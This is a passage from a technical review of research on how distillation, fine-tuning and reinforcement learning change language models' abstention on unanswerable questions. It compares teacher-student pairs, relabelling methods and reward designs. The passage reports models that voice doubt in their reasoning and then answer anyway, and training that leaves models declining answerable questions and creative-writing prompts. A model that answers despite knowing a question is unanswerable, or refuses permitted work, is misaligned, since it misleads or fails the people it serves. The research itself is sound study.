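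| Original model | After further training | Correct abstention, before | Correct abstention, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 66% | 46% | 78% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | s1.1 32B | 71% | 43% | 75% | 80% |
| Tülu 3 70B | Tülu 3 70B with reinforcement learning | 67% | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 8B with reinforcement learning | 53% | 51% | 74% | 75% |

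The Llama model lost 20 points and the Qwen model 28. The average, 24, is the "24%" in Kirichenko and colleagues' headline result. The losses are 30% and 39% of the original abstentions, respectively. The paper doesn't name the model that wrote the traces for s1.1, so the Llama pair is the clearer example of transfer between families.

On two of the sets of maths problems, the R1 student abstained much less than Llama 3.3 on the unanswerable versions without being more accurate on the answerable ones. Llama 3.3 already got more than 97% of the answerable questions right, and the R1 student did slightly worse.

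Kirichenko and colleagues found that the reasoning models often invented the missing information and carried on. They also found more expressions of doubt in the reasoning than in the final replies, so the models could raise a problem with the question and then answer it anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models register internally that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain. A system prompt describing the situations that call for abstention helped both kinds of model, so some of the ability evidently survived the training.

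When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit in steps from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its abstention rate stayed about the same on one set of maths problems and fell on another.

The test may have caused part of the drop, though. Once s1.1 had finished reasoning or reached the limit, the evaluation code added "Final Answer:" and let the model continue. After that cue, a model is probably more likely to give a number than to ask about the dog's weight. The original Qwen model didn't get this cue. Retesting s1.1 without it would show how much of the 28-point drop the cue caused.

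### Was it the family or the reasoning?

Training Llama on R1's traces gave it both text from another family and practice in long reasoning. Separating their effects would require a third model, trained on the same problems but with traces from a Llama reasoning model. AbstentionBench does not include such a model, so results from reinforcement learning without a teacher have to serve as a substitute.

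In the Tülu models, training that rewarded correct answers lowered correct abstention by only one or two points. Kirichenko and colleagues present this as a sign that such training harms abstention, but changes this small are weak evidence of harm. They aren't strong evidence of safety either, because average accuracy also moved by no more than a point, so this stage may have been too mild to change much.

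OpenAI's o1, a more thoroughly trained reasoning model, had a correct abstention rate of 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%. This shows that a model can reason at length and still abstain correctly about as often as an ordinary assistant. It isn't a before-and-after comparison, because o1 may not have been built from GPT-4o.

Newer work suggests that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what it rewards. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewarded a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for handling unanswerable questions well, and the model declined them more reliably afterwards. According to *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), even a reward for efficient reasoning can improve abstention.

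Distillation can also improve abstention when the training questions include unanswerable ones. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) used questions that each came with a passage. The passage didn't answer 27% of the training questions in an experiment with Qwen3 models and 50% in one with Llama models. The students then abstained correctly on 71.6% and 73.0% of the unanswerable test questions, respectively, more often than the stronger of their two teachers.

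A simpler explanation for the Llama result is that R1's traces rarely showed a model declining to answer. Reasoning datasets concentrate on mathematics and code problems whose answers can be checked automatically, and their traces nearly always end with an answer. A student trained on many thousands of these traces learns that reasoning leads to an answer. Traces from a Llama teacher on the same problems would probably teach it the same thing. Kirichenko and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model abstained much less on questions with missing context after ordinary fine-tuning, an earlier stage of its training. They suspect that the training data contained few such questions.

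### Safety refusals

Kirichenko and colleagues left out the safety questions in one of their source datasets, so the 20-point drop doesn't show whether safety refusals also fell. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis* found that the internal directions for abstention and safety refusal are similar in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, which is a reason to expect some connection. But the effect on safety refusals depends on what the student learned. If it learned to decline less often in general, it should lose both behaviours. If it learned to fill in missing information, it would answer the question about the dog but might still refuse a harmful request, which usually has nothing missing. Safety tests on Llama 3.3 and its R1 student can distinguish these two cases.

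Li, Kong and colleagues found that distillation on maths prompts also made students more like their teachers in science and programming. They warn that unwanted behaviour could spread in the same way to areas nobody is monitoring, so developers shouldn't assume that maths traces have no effect on safety.

### Do students learn less from another family's traces?

The abstention results come from student models that learned to reason from another family's traces. Such traces might still be harder to learn from in general, which would help explain why the Gemma and Qwen students hardly changed in the verification-trace swap.

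Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, ran the broadest test. They had eleven teacher models solve the same 5,000 maths problems, then fine-tuned five student models separately on each teacher's traces, giving 55 pairs. They repeated each pairing three times with fresh traces and averaged the results. The table shows accuracy on four maths benchmarks for some of the pairs.

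| Teacher | Teacher's own accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B student | Qwen2.5-7B student | Qwen3-4B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1% | 28.1% | 47.3% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 91.2% | 22.0% | 45.0% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3% | 28.2% | 51.8% | 61.9% |
| Nemotron-Super | 82.3% | 23.7% | 48.3% | 56.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3% | 15.2% | 40.7% | 47.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83.4% | 17.9% | 42.7% | 48.4% |
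| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7% | 14.5% | 35.2% | 40.2% |

Traces from OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models made poor training data. For four of the five students, only Microsoft's Phi-4 was a worse teacher, even though GPT-OSS-120B is much better at mathematics than several of the models that taught more effectively. Yang, Lai and colleagues suggest that reasoning from distant families is harder to learn from. They also conclude that no simple rule based on size or family predicts which teacher-student pairs will work.

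The table supports the conclusion better than the suggestion. R1 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking are equally accurate, but all five students did better when trained on R1's traces, even though four of them were Qwen models. The best teacher for the Llama student was a small Qwen model, while Nvidia's Nemotron-Super, which is built on Llama, came sixth. GPT-OSS and Phi-4 were poor teachers for all five students. None of the students came from either of those families, so the study can't show whether their traces suit students from the same family or are just hard to learn from.

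What did predict success was how the traces looked to the student before training. Yang, Lai and colleagues used two measures for each token. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gives the token, so it is high for unexpected ones. Rank is the token's position when the student's options are sorted from most to least likely. They then calculated

rank–surprisal ratio = sum of the ranks ÷ sum of the surprisals

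over the whole trace. A low ratio is good. A token with a probability of 10% that is the student's second choice has a surprisal of 2.3 and a ratio of 2 ÷ 2.3, or 0.87. It is unexpected, but within easy reach. If the token has a probability of 1% and is the student's twelfth choice, the ratio is 12 ÷ 4.6, or 2.6. A token the student already expects with 90% probability has a ratio of about 9.5, because there is almost nothing to learn from it. Across the teachers, the ranking by this ratio closely matched the ranking by the student's final accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.86.

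Familiarity alone was a worse predictor of how much the student learned. Traces from Mistral AI's Magistral-Small were slightly more predictable to the Qwen2.5-7B student than those from Qwen3-8B (average surprisal 0.55 against 0.65), but training on them led to lower accuracy (47.6% against 52.0%). GPT-OSS-20B's traces were far less predictable, at 1.36. Calculating surprisal for the swapped verification traces would take little compute and would show whether Gemma's wording was unusually hard for Qwen to predict.

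The style of the reasoning seems to matter somewhat even when the content stays the same. *TraceForge* (2026) reports that training on reasoning written in the student family's own style beat training on the teacher's original reasoning by 3.7 and 7.1 points, with the same questions and answers.

Students can also struggle to use traces from a teacher in their own family. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, worked only with Qwen3 models. They gave a student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and checked whether it could finish the rest. The 0.6-billion-parameter student succeeded 71% of the time and the 4-billion-parameter student 92%. Larger students would solve more of these problems without help, so the figures don't measure compatibility alone.

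### Why probabilities transfer worse than text

Differences between families show more clearly in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. In *CompassOPD*, Gu, Si and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B separately with two larger teachers of similar ability, one from Qwen3 and one from Qwen3.5. Because the two generations may split text into tokens differently, the researchers matched the models' scores over stretches of text with common boundaries. The student kept improving at maths with the Qwen3 teacher but soon levelled off with the Qwen3.5 teacher.

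Both teachers come from Alibaba, so "cross-family" here means the next generation of the same product line. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because Gu and colleagues first fine-tuned the cross-family student on its teacher's traces.

A better teacher made almost no difference. The large Qwen3.5 model scored 16.7 points higher than Qwen3.5-4B, but their students ended up 0.1 points apart. To find out why, Gu and colleagues split the training signal into two parts. Let *S* be the probability the student gives to a piece of its own text, *T* the strong teacher's probability for it, and *R* that of a small, weak model from the teacher's family. Standard on-policy distillation makes the text more likely if log *T* − log *S* is positive and less likely if it is negative. This can be rewritten as

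log T − log S = (log R − log S) + (log T − log R)

The first bracket is the offset between the two families, which is present even with a weak teacher. The second bracket is what the strong teacher adds.

Suppose the student gives a step in a proof a probability of 20%, the weak model gives it 5% and the strong teacher gives it 10%. The strong teacher gives the step a higher probability than its weak relative does, which is a hint that the step is good. But training makes the step less likely, because the offset of log(0.05 ÷ 0.20) = −1.39 outweighs the teacher's contribution of +0.69, and the total is log(0.10 ÷ 0.20) = −0.69. In practice, a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters pushed the student in the same direction as the large one on 70% of the text.

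CompassOPD drops the offset, trains on log *T* − log *R*, and adds a term that keeps the student near its starting point. The next table shows average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks, with the large Qwen3.5 model as the teacher. Both kinds of distillation started from the student already trained on the teacher's text.

| Student | Before training | After training on the teacher's text | After standard distillation | After CompassOPD |
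|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite4.1-3B (IBM) | 12.7% | 24.4% | 25.4% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3-4B (Alibaba) | 26.2% | 28.8% | 34.9% | 37.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B (Allen Institute for AI) | 12.8% | 30.4% | 32.9% | 34.7% |

With the offset gone, stronger teachers again produced stronger students. As Gu and colleagues put the offset back in stages, Granite's accuracy fell steadily, which is good evidence for their explanation, at least in mathematics.

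The results don't show that CompassOPD would help with abstention, which was not tested. On factual questions, much of the difference between a large model and a small one is that the large one has learned more facts. When only the large model has learned a fact, it gives the answer a higher probability, and "I don't know" a lower one, than the small model from the same family does. CompassOPD would pass that shift to the student, whether or not the student has learned the fact. Removing the difference between families could therefore leave the knowledge mismatch unchanged.

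### Kinship closer than family

Li, Kong and colleagues also found that a related teacher works better. They call two models "same-origin" if one was trained from the other or both were trained from the same saved model, which is a narrower relation than family. Polaris-7B, for instance, was trained from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student of R1, so the two are same-origin. Light-R1-14B was trained from the 14-billion-parameter student, so it counts as cross-origin for the smaller student, even though both come from Qwen2.5 models and learned from R1.

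Light-R1-14B is better at maths than Polaris-7B, but in on-policy distillation it produced a much weaker 7-billion-parameter student. Polaris-7B, the same-origin teacher, brought the student close to its own level, including on Chinese problems and programming, after training on English maths alone. Students of cross-origin teachers improved mainly on the kind of problem they had trained on. During training, the overlap between the teacher's and student's 16 most likely next tokens grew when they had the same origin, but stayed flat or declined with cross-origin teachers.

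In the main comparisons, the same-origin teacher was the same size as the student and the cross-origin teacher was larger, so size may account for some of the difference. All these models descend from Qwen2.5, so the study can't show what happens between families. If a teacher's suitability depends on sharing a starting point with the student, as it also seems to in subliminal learning, then "same family" is too loose a criterion.

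Two of their other results bear on abstention. Problems the teacher never solved were as useful for training as problems it always solved, so the student seems to learn a way of reasoning more than a set of answers. The student can also pick up the teacher's weaknesses. JustRL-1.5B is strong in maths but worse at science than the student it taught, and training lowered the student's science score even when all the prompts were about maths. A closely related teacher that had stopped abstaining might therefore do more harm than a distant one, because the student would pick up more of its habits.

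### Not learning the traces, or learning them too well

The failed trace swap and the R1 distillations both leave a student that answers when it should abstain, but they seem to be opposite problems. In the swap, training did not change one Qwen student's results at all. The R1 student changed a great deal and lost abstention as it did.

A student model can adopt the checking habits in another family's traces, even when this means checking its own work less often. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 40,000 traces from Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Before training, Qwen went back over earlier steps in every trace. Afterwards it did so in 12.6% of traces, close to the 10.6% rate in the Kimi traces it was trained on. Those traces don't show how Kimi normally reasons, because it had been given the correct result and told to be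 concise.

The amount of training may explain why the verification traces had less effect. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned their students on Qwen3.5's text with a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and up to about 3,560 updates. The trace swap used a learning rate 40 times lower and at most 274 updates.

If so, more training would help the swapped students learn the check. It would not fix the R1 student, which needs examples that end in an abstention. More training could also give the swapped students the R1 student's problem, because a student that learns another model's traces also learns when that model answers instead of abstaining.

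Counting how often the swapped students write the check, as the chemistry study did with backtracking, would help show which problem they have. A low score can also come from a formatting error. In the Llama experiment with questions about passages, one of the competing distillation methods collapsed, and the researchers noticed that its student was starting its reasoning with the wrong character, which broke the required format.

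## Fitting borrowed training data to what the student knows

Relabelling borrowed data to match the student's knowledge should fix it if it fails because the labels describe the teacher's knowledge, even when the rest of the text still comes from elsewhere. Relabelling should help much less if the data fails because model families represent uncertainty differently. Several groups have fitted training data to a student's knowledge, mostly to reduce hallucination, and their students generally made fewer false claims. This supports the first explanation, although nobody appears to have tried relabelling verification traces from another family in this way.

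### An exam for every student

Wan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Verification to Nip Hallucination in the Bud*, worked with 70,000 instructions and responses from WizardLM, a dataset whose makers generated it with OpenAI models. The students were Pythia 7B, Mistral 7B, and two sizes of Llama-2, so all of them learned from another family's text. Before training, each student sat an exam:

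1. GPT-3.5 decides whether an instruction requires factual knowledge.
2. If it does, GPT-3.5 writes a short passage containing that knowledge and three multiple-choice questions about it, with four options each.
3. The student answers the questions. The example counts as consistent with its knowledge only if it gets all three right.

A student that guesses passes one exam in 64. But picking the right option is easier than recalling a fact unaided, so the exam may overestimate what the student knows. Any mistakes GPT-3.5 makes also end up in the answer key.

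Wan and colleagues tried three treatments for examples that the student failed. Open-book tuning adds the passage to the instruction, so the student no longer has to answer from memory. Discard tuning drops the example. Refusal tuning, which this report calls abstention training, replaces the response with a statement that the model doesn't know the required facts.

The table shows results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The hallucination rate is the share of answers, excluding abstentions, in which GPT-4 found a factual conflict.

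| Student | Hallucination, ordinary training | Open-book | Discard | Refusal tuning | Abstention after refusal tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 7B | 85.1% | 86.2% | 82.8% | 60.0% | 94.7% |
| Llama-2 7B | 63.8% | 59.0% | 54.3% | 49.2% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.6% | 58.5% | 57.5% | 52.6% | 19.1% |
| Llama-2 13B | 50.5% | 46.8% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 22.3% |

Every student had the same instructions, examiner and procedure, but Pythia abstained about five times as often as Mistral. Pythia had trained on much less text and failed the exam on about 30% of the dataset, more than the other two 7B models. Its hallucination rate of 60% is based on only about five answers, because it declined to answer nearly all the other questions. GPT-4's helpfulness rating for Pythia fell from 4.5 to 1.1 out of 10, while its rating for Mistral fell from 6.4 to 5.5.

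The share of abstention labels doesn't fully determine how often a student abstains, though. Abstention labels made up 30% of Pythia's training data, but it abstained on 95% of TruthfulQA questions. Llama-2 13B failed fewer exams than Llama-2 7B but abstained more often on three of the four test sets.

### Checking one claim at a time

A long response may contain a dozen facts, only one of which the student lacks. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, therefore test each claim separately. They fine-tuned two base models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo 3 7B, on 3,468 prompts and responses from OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations that volunteers wrote. Their main method, Recall Rewrite, uses OpenAI's GPT-5 mini for everything except the student's answers:

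1. GPT-5 mini splits each response into claims and marks those that require stored knowledge.
2. It writes five questions about each marked claim.
3. The student answers each question twice.
4. GPT-5 mini judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated.
5. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one.
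6. GPT-5 mini rewrites the response without the unknown claims. If too little remains, it writes an abstention.

Qwen knew 79% of the marked claims, and 302 of the responses became abstentions. One response correctly attributed a lyric to "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles, but Qwen named U2's "Beautiful Day" in all ten of its answers. Because Recall Rewrite tests whether the student can recall a claim, not whether it is true, the rewritten response says that the model has insufficient information.

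The test sometimes removes claims it should keep. About 5% of the removed claims had support from at least six of Qwen's ten answers. One such claim gave the year Warsaw became a capital. Qwen gave the right year in nine of its ten answers, but all five questions also asked for the city, which it got wrong three times.

Becker and colleagues compared Recall Rewrite with three other ways of fitting the data to the student:

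- **FLAME**, an earlier method, replaces factual responses with the base model's own, without checking them.
- **UNIT-cut**, also earlier, keeps the human response but deletes claims to which the student gives a low probability.
- **Evidence Rewrite** starts from the base model's own response and deletes claims that Wikipedia doesn't support.

They tested the students on WildHalu questions about 500 entities in many fields, and on biographies of 500 people. An automatic fact-checker counted the true and false claims. The table shows the results for Qwen.

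| Training data | WildHalu, true claims | Share true | Abstentions | Biographies, true claims | Share true | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 8,059 | 76.6% | 2 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 4 |
| FLAME | 7,882 | 73.0% | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 6 |
| UNIT-cut | 8,111 | 81.2% | 0 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 7,842 | 80.1% | 1 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 6,157 | 84.2% | 55 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 252 |

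Recall Rewrite produced the highest share of true claims and by far the most abstentions. These percentages imply that it cut the false claims in biographies from about 9,000 to 2,000, but also removed 2,500 true ones. Its result on WildHalu was poor, because it removed more true claims (about 1,900) than false ones (about 1,300). UNIT-cut removed fewer false claims but hardly any true ones, so a developer who wants informative answers might reasonably prefer it.

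Becker and colleagues also report a score that counts every abstention as fully accurate. It rises from 34% to 76% on the biographies, but the biographies the model wrote average about 52%.

FLAME's failure matters for the dispute over representations because its factual responses came from the student's own base model. They should therefore suit the student's internal workings better than any other text in the comparison, but they didn't help. Qwen did learn to abstain after training on Recall Rewrite's text, which came from volunteers and GPT-5 mini. So self-generated text is not enough when it contains guesses, and text from other sources can work when someone removes what the student doesn't know. The comparison is imperfect because FLAME doesn't add abstentions to the data.

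Results for OLMo were similar but weaker. Recall Rewrite raised the share of true claims in OLMo's biographies from 37.3% to 47.3% and the number of abstentions from 3 to 120.

### Proper and needless abstentions

UnknownBench tests abstention more directly by mixing answerable questions with unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions rest on false premises, ask about invented concepts, or replace a noun in an ordinary question with something that doesn't exist. The table shows how often Qwen abstained on each kind of question. The figures for answerable questions follow from the precision and recall that Becker and colleagues report.

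| Training data | False premise, unanswerable | Answerable | Invented concept, unanswerable | Answerable | Swapped noun, unanswerable | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 56.6% | 11.5% | 43.9% | 11.7% | 50.7% | 24.2% |
| FLAME | 55.5% | 11.9% | 43.9% | 12.6% | 53.1% | 25.2% |
| UNIT-cut | 59.1% | 16.9% | 37.7% | 14.3% | 61.7% | 31.9% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 54.8% | 10.8% | 39.1% | 12.1% | 49.3% | 24.1% |
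| Recall Rewrite | 64.1% | 22.5% | 66.3% | 26.6% | 79.1% | 47.3% |

Recall Rewrite roughly doubled the abstentions on answerable questions. On the false-premise set, it gained 7.5 points from proper abstention but lost 11 to needless abstention, so its overall accuracy fell slightly. It did better on the other two sets, especially the one with invented concepts.

Some of the abstentions counted as needless may be correct for Qwen, because UnknownBench counts a question as answerable if it has an answer, even if a 4-billion-parameter model hasn't learned it. The unanswerable questions are also a limited test, because a model can decline them without recognising the gaps in its own knowledge.

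Other abstentions were clearly needless. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, the Recall Rewrite model declined 30 of 541 prompts, and most of those asked for creative writing. Average performance on four tests of general ability fell by only 0.9 points.

### The same abstentions with different answers

In their most informative experiment, Becker and colleagues built three training sets from the same prompts, each with 302 abstentions and 1,777 answers. The sets differed in how many of the answers' factual claims were known to Qwen: all in the first, half in the second and none in the third.

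| Claims known to Qwen | WildHalu, abstentions | Share true | Biographies, abstentions | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97 | 84.7% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 45 | 78.7% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 22 | 79.0% | 4 | 39.1% |

When the answers in its training data included unknown claims, Qwen declined only 4 of 500 biographies, even though the data also contained 302 explicit abstentions. This resembles the failed trace swap, but a mismatch between model families can't explain the difference here, because the student and the text sources were the same each time. The blind-guess account of Kang and colleagues can explain it. If unfamiliar facts appear in the answers as well as behind the abstentions, training links unfamiliarity to abstention less strongly.

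The experiment used one student and one dataset, and the answers with only unknown claims were somewhat shorter. The experiment shows that mismatched knowledge alone can suppress abstention, but not that it did so in the swap. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B probably know many of the same facts, so the Gemma student would have seen far less unfamiliar material than these Qwen students did. Training sets with 80% or 90% known claims would show how much mismatch it takes to suppress abstention.

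The number of abstentions matters too. When Becker and colleagues reduced it from 302 to 100 in the ordinary version of Recall Rewrite, Qwen declined 66 biographies instead of 252, and its share of true claims fell to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT-cut's.

### Confidence labels from the student's own answers

A developer can also replace the choice between answering and abstaining with a level of confidence. Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, do this without a separate teacher, despite the name. The model being trained supplies its own labels:

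1. It answers each question 100 times, and the researchers group answers that mean the same thing.
2. The share of samples in each group is a first estimate of confidence. If 70 of 100 samples give option C, this estimate is 0.7.
3. The researchers use the reference answers to calibrate these estimates, much as Xiao and colleagues recalibrated their predictor.
4. They sort the results into five levels, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and add the level to the answer.
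5. They fine-tune the same model on these annotated answers.

Afterwards, the model states its confidence in a single reply, without further sampling. The table compares this with prompting the original model for a confidence level. SocialIQA is a set of questions about social situations.

| Model and test | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained | Accuracy, prompted | Accuracy, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
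| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.548 | 0.743 | 61.3% | 53.2% |
| Ministral-8B, MMLU | 0.587 | 0.693 | 63.7% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SocialIQA | 0.545 | 0.784 | 68.5% | 65.3% |
| Ministral-8B, SocialIQA | 0.539 | 0.632 | 72.1% | 71.2% |

Confidence became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but accuracy fell in every case, including by 8 points for Llama on MMLU. One possible cause is that the training data includes some wrong answers, marked with low confidence. In a smaller model, allowing up to three wrong answers per question raised AUROC from 0.723 to 0.757 and lowered accuracy from 52.9% to 44.7%. Masking the wrong answers, as Altinisik and colleagues did in their verification traces, might avoid some of this loss, though Hager and colleagues didn't try it.

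They also found a risk in reusing popular datasets. FLAN-T5, a Google model, had already trained on the questions used to label its confidence. For this model, uncertainty distillation did slightly worse than token probabilities (AUROC 0.873 against 0.892). A student that has memorised the borrowed questions will seem more knowledgeable on them than it is on other questions.

### Rewards that follow the student's knowledge

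Labels made before training go out of date as the student changes. Reinforcement learning avoids this by grading the student's current answers. *TruthRL*, a method from 2025, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one. If the student is right with probability *p*, answering earns 2*p* − 1 on average, so it should answer when *p* is above 50%. Changing the reward for abstaining to *r* moves this threshold to (1 + *r*) ÷ 2. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in practice, adjusting this reward controls the balance between accuracy and hallucination.

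In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that this fixed reward can teach a model to abstain on everything. Training samples a group of replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose six of eight replies are wrong and two are abstentions. The average is −0.75, so the abstentions become more likely. Early in training, groups like this are much more common than groups that would discourage abstention. Once the model always abstains, every reply gets the same reward and learning stops.

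KARL makes the reward depend on what the student can currently do. If at least one reply in the group is right, right answers earn 1 and both wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. The first stage of training applies this rule to half the questions and rewards only right answers on the other half. The second stage applies the rule to all questions.

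The table shows results on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Precision follows from the other figures.

| Method | Llama, correct | Wrong | Abstained | Precision | Qwen, correct | Wrong | Abstained | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 41.2% | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | 34.1% |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 18.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 87.4% | 73.8% |
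| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 56.3% | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% | 37.0% |
| Fixed reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 75.2% | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 70.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 71.9% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 52.1% |

Llama answered more questions correctly with KARL than with prompting, and gave less than a third as many wrong answers. Compared with the fixed reward, KARL led Qwen to give 14.4 more correct answers per hundred questions but also 19.1 more wrong ones, so it is better only if a wrong answer does less than about three-quarters as much harm as a correct one does good.

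The two-stage schedule seems to matter more than the new reward. The training method divides rewards by their spread within each group, so the new rule has the same effect as the fixed one when a group contains only two kinds of reply. They differ only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Consistent with this, using KARL's rule from the start gave Llama 36.0% correct answers and 50.0% abstentions, close to the fixed reward's results.

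The rule can also count a question as known when the student usually gets it wrong. A student that answers a question correctly 10% of the time has a 57% chance of getting it right at least once in eight attempts, and if it does, training penalises it for abstaining. *REIN* (2026) uses the same "at least one" test and acknowledges that the resulting boundary between known and unknown depends on the number of samples.

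Borrowed data could also help with another limitation of reinforcement learning. When Gao and colleagues rewarded only right answers throughout the first stage, Llama stopped abstaining altogether, and the second stage couldn't reverse this because there were no abstentions left to reward. Traces from another model family could supply the first examples of how to abstain, and rewards on the student's own answers could then teach it when to do so.

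### What can be borrowed, and what it costs

All of these methods can borrow much of their training data, but they have to use the student's own answers to determine what it knows.

| Method | What can be borrowed | What the student must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues' exam | Instructions, responses, passages, exam questions | 3 multiple-choice answers per factual instruction |
| Recall Rewrite | Prompts, responses, claims, questions, judge | 10 short answers per claim, or about 115 per example |
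| Uncertainty distillation | Questions, reference answers | 100 answers per question |
| KARL | Questions, reference answers, grader | A group of answers per question, repeated during training |

The helper model can come from a different family than the student. Gao and colleagues used a Llama model to grade Qwen's answers, much as a Gemma model had helped build Qwen's verification traces.

Recall Rewrite cost $43.98 in API fees for the Qwen student, or about 1.3 cents per example, not counting the computing needed for Qwen's answers. About two-thirds of this paid for splitting responses into claims and writing questions, and the results could be reused for another student. At the same rate, a million examples would cost about $12,700, and Becker and colleagues say that large datasets will need a cheaper method. One option is to use the student's hidden states, as in *Purging the Gray Zone*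 (2026), which trains a probe to separate known questions from unknown ones, then builds its training set from the questions farthest from the boundary.

Borrowing saves little for plain "I don't know" labels, but more for long responses, where the writing is the expensive part.

None of these studies compares relabelled cross-family traces with self-generated ones. Wan and colleagues used text from another family without a self-generated version, while the borrowed responses that Becker and colleagues used alongside self-generated ones came from people. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) offers a proof that learning to judge external traces can carry over to a model's own, but the proof assumes that the two kinds of trace have similar internal representations, which is the point in dispute. Altinisik and colleagues acknowledge that borrowed traces may contain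 knowledge the student lacks, but they didn't train a student on traces corrected for this.

Relabelling a verification trace is harder than relabelling a single answer. Suppose a Qwen trace contains the same correct answer twice, but the Gemma student doesn't know the fact. The trace is supposed to teach the student to abstain when the two answers disagree, so changing its last line to "I don't know" would break that rule. To keep the rule, the developer would have to replace Qwen's answers with Gemma's and judge them again. The questions would still be borrowed, but the rest of the trace would be self-generated.
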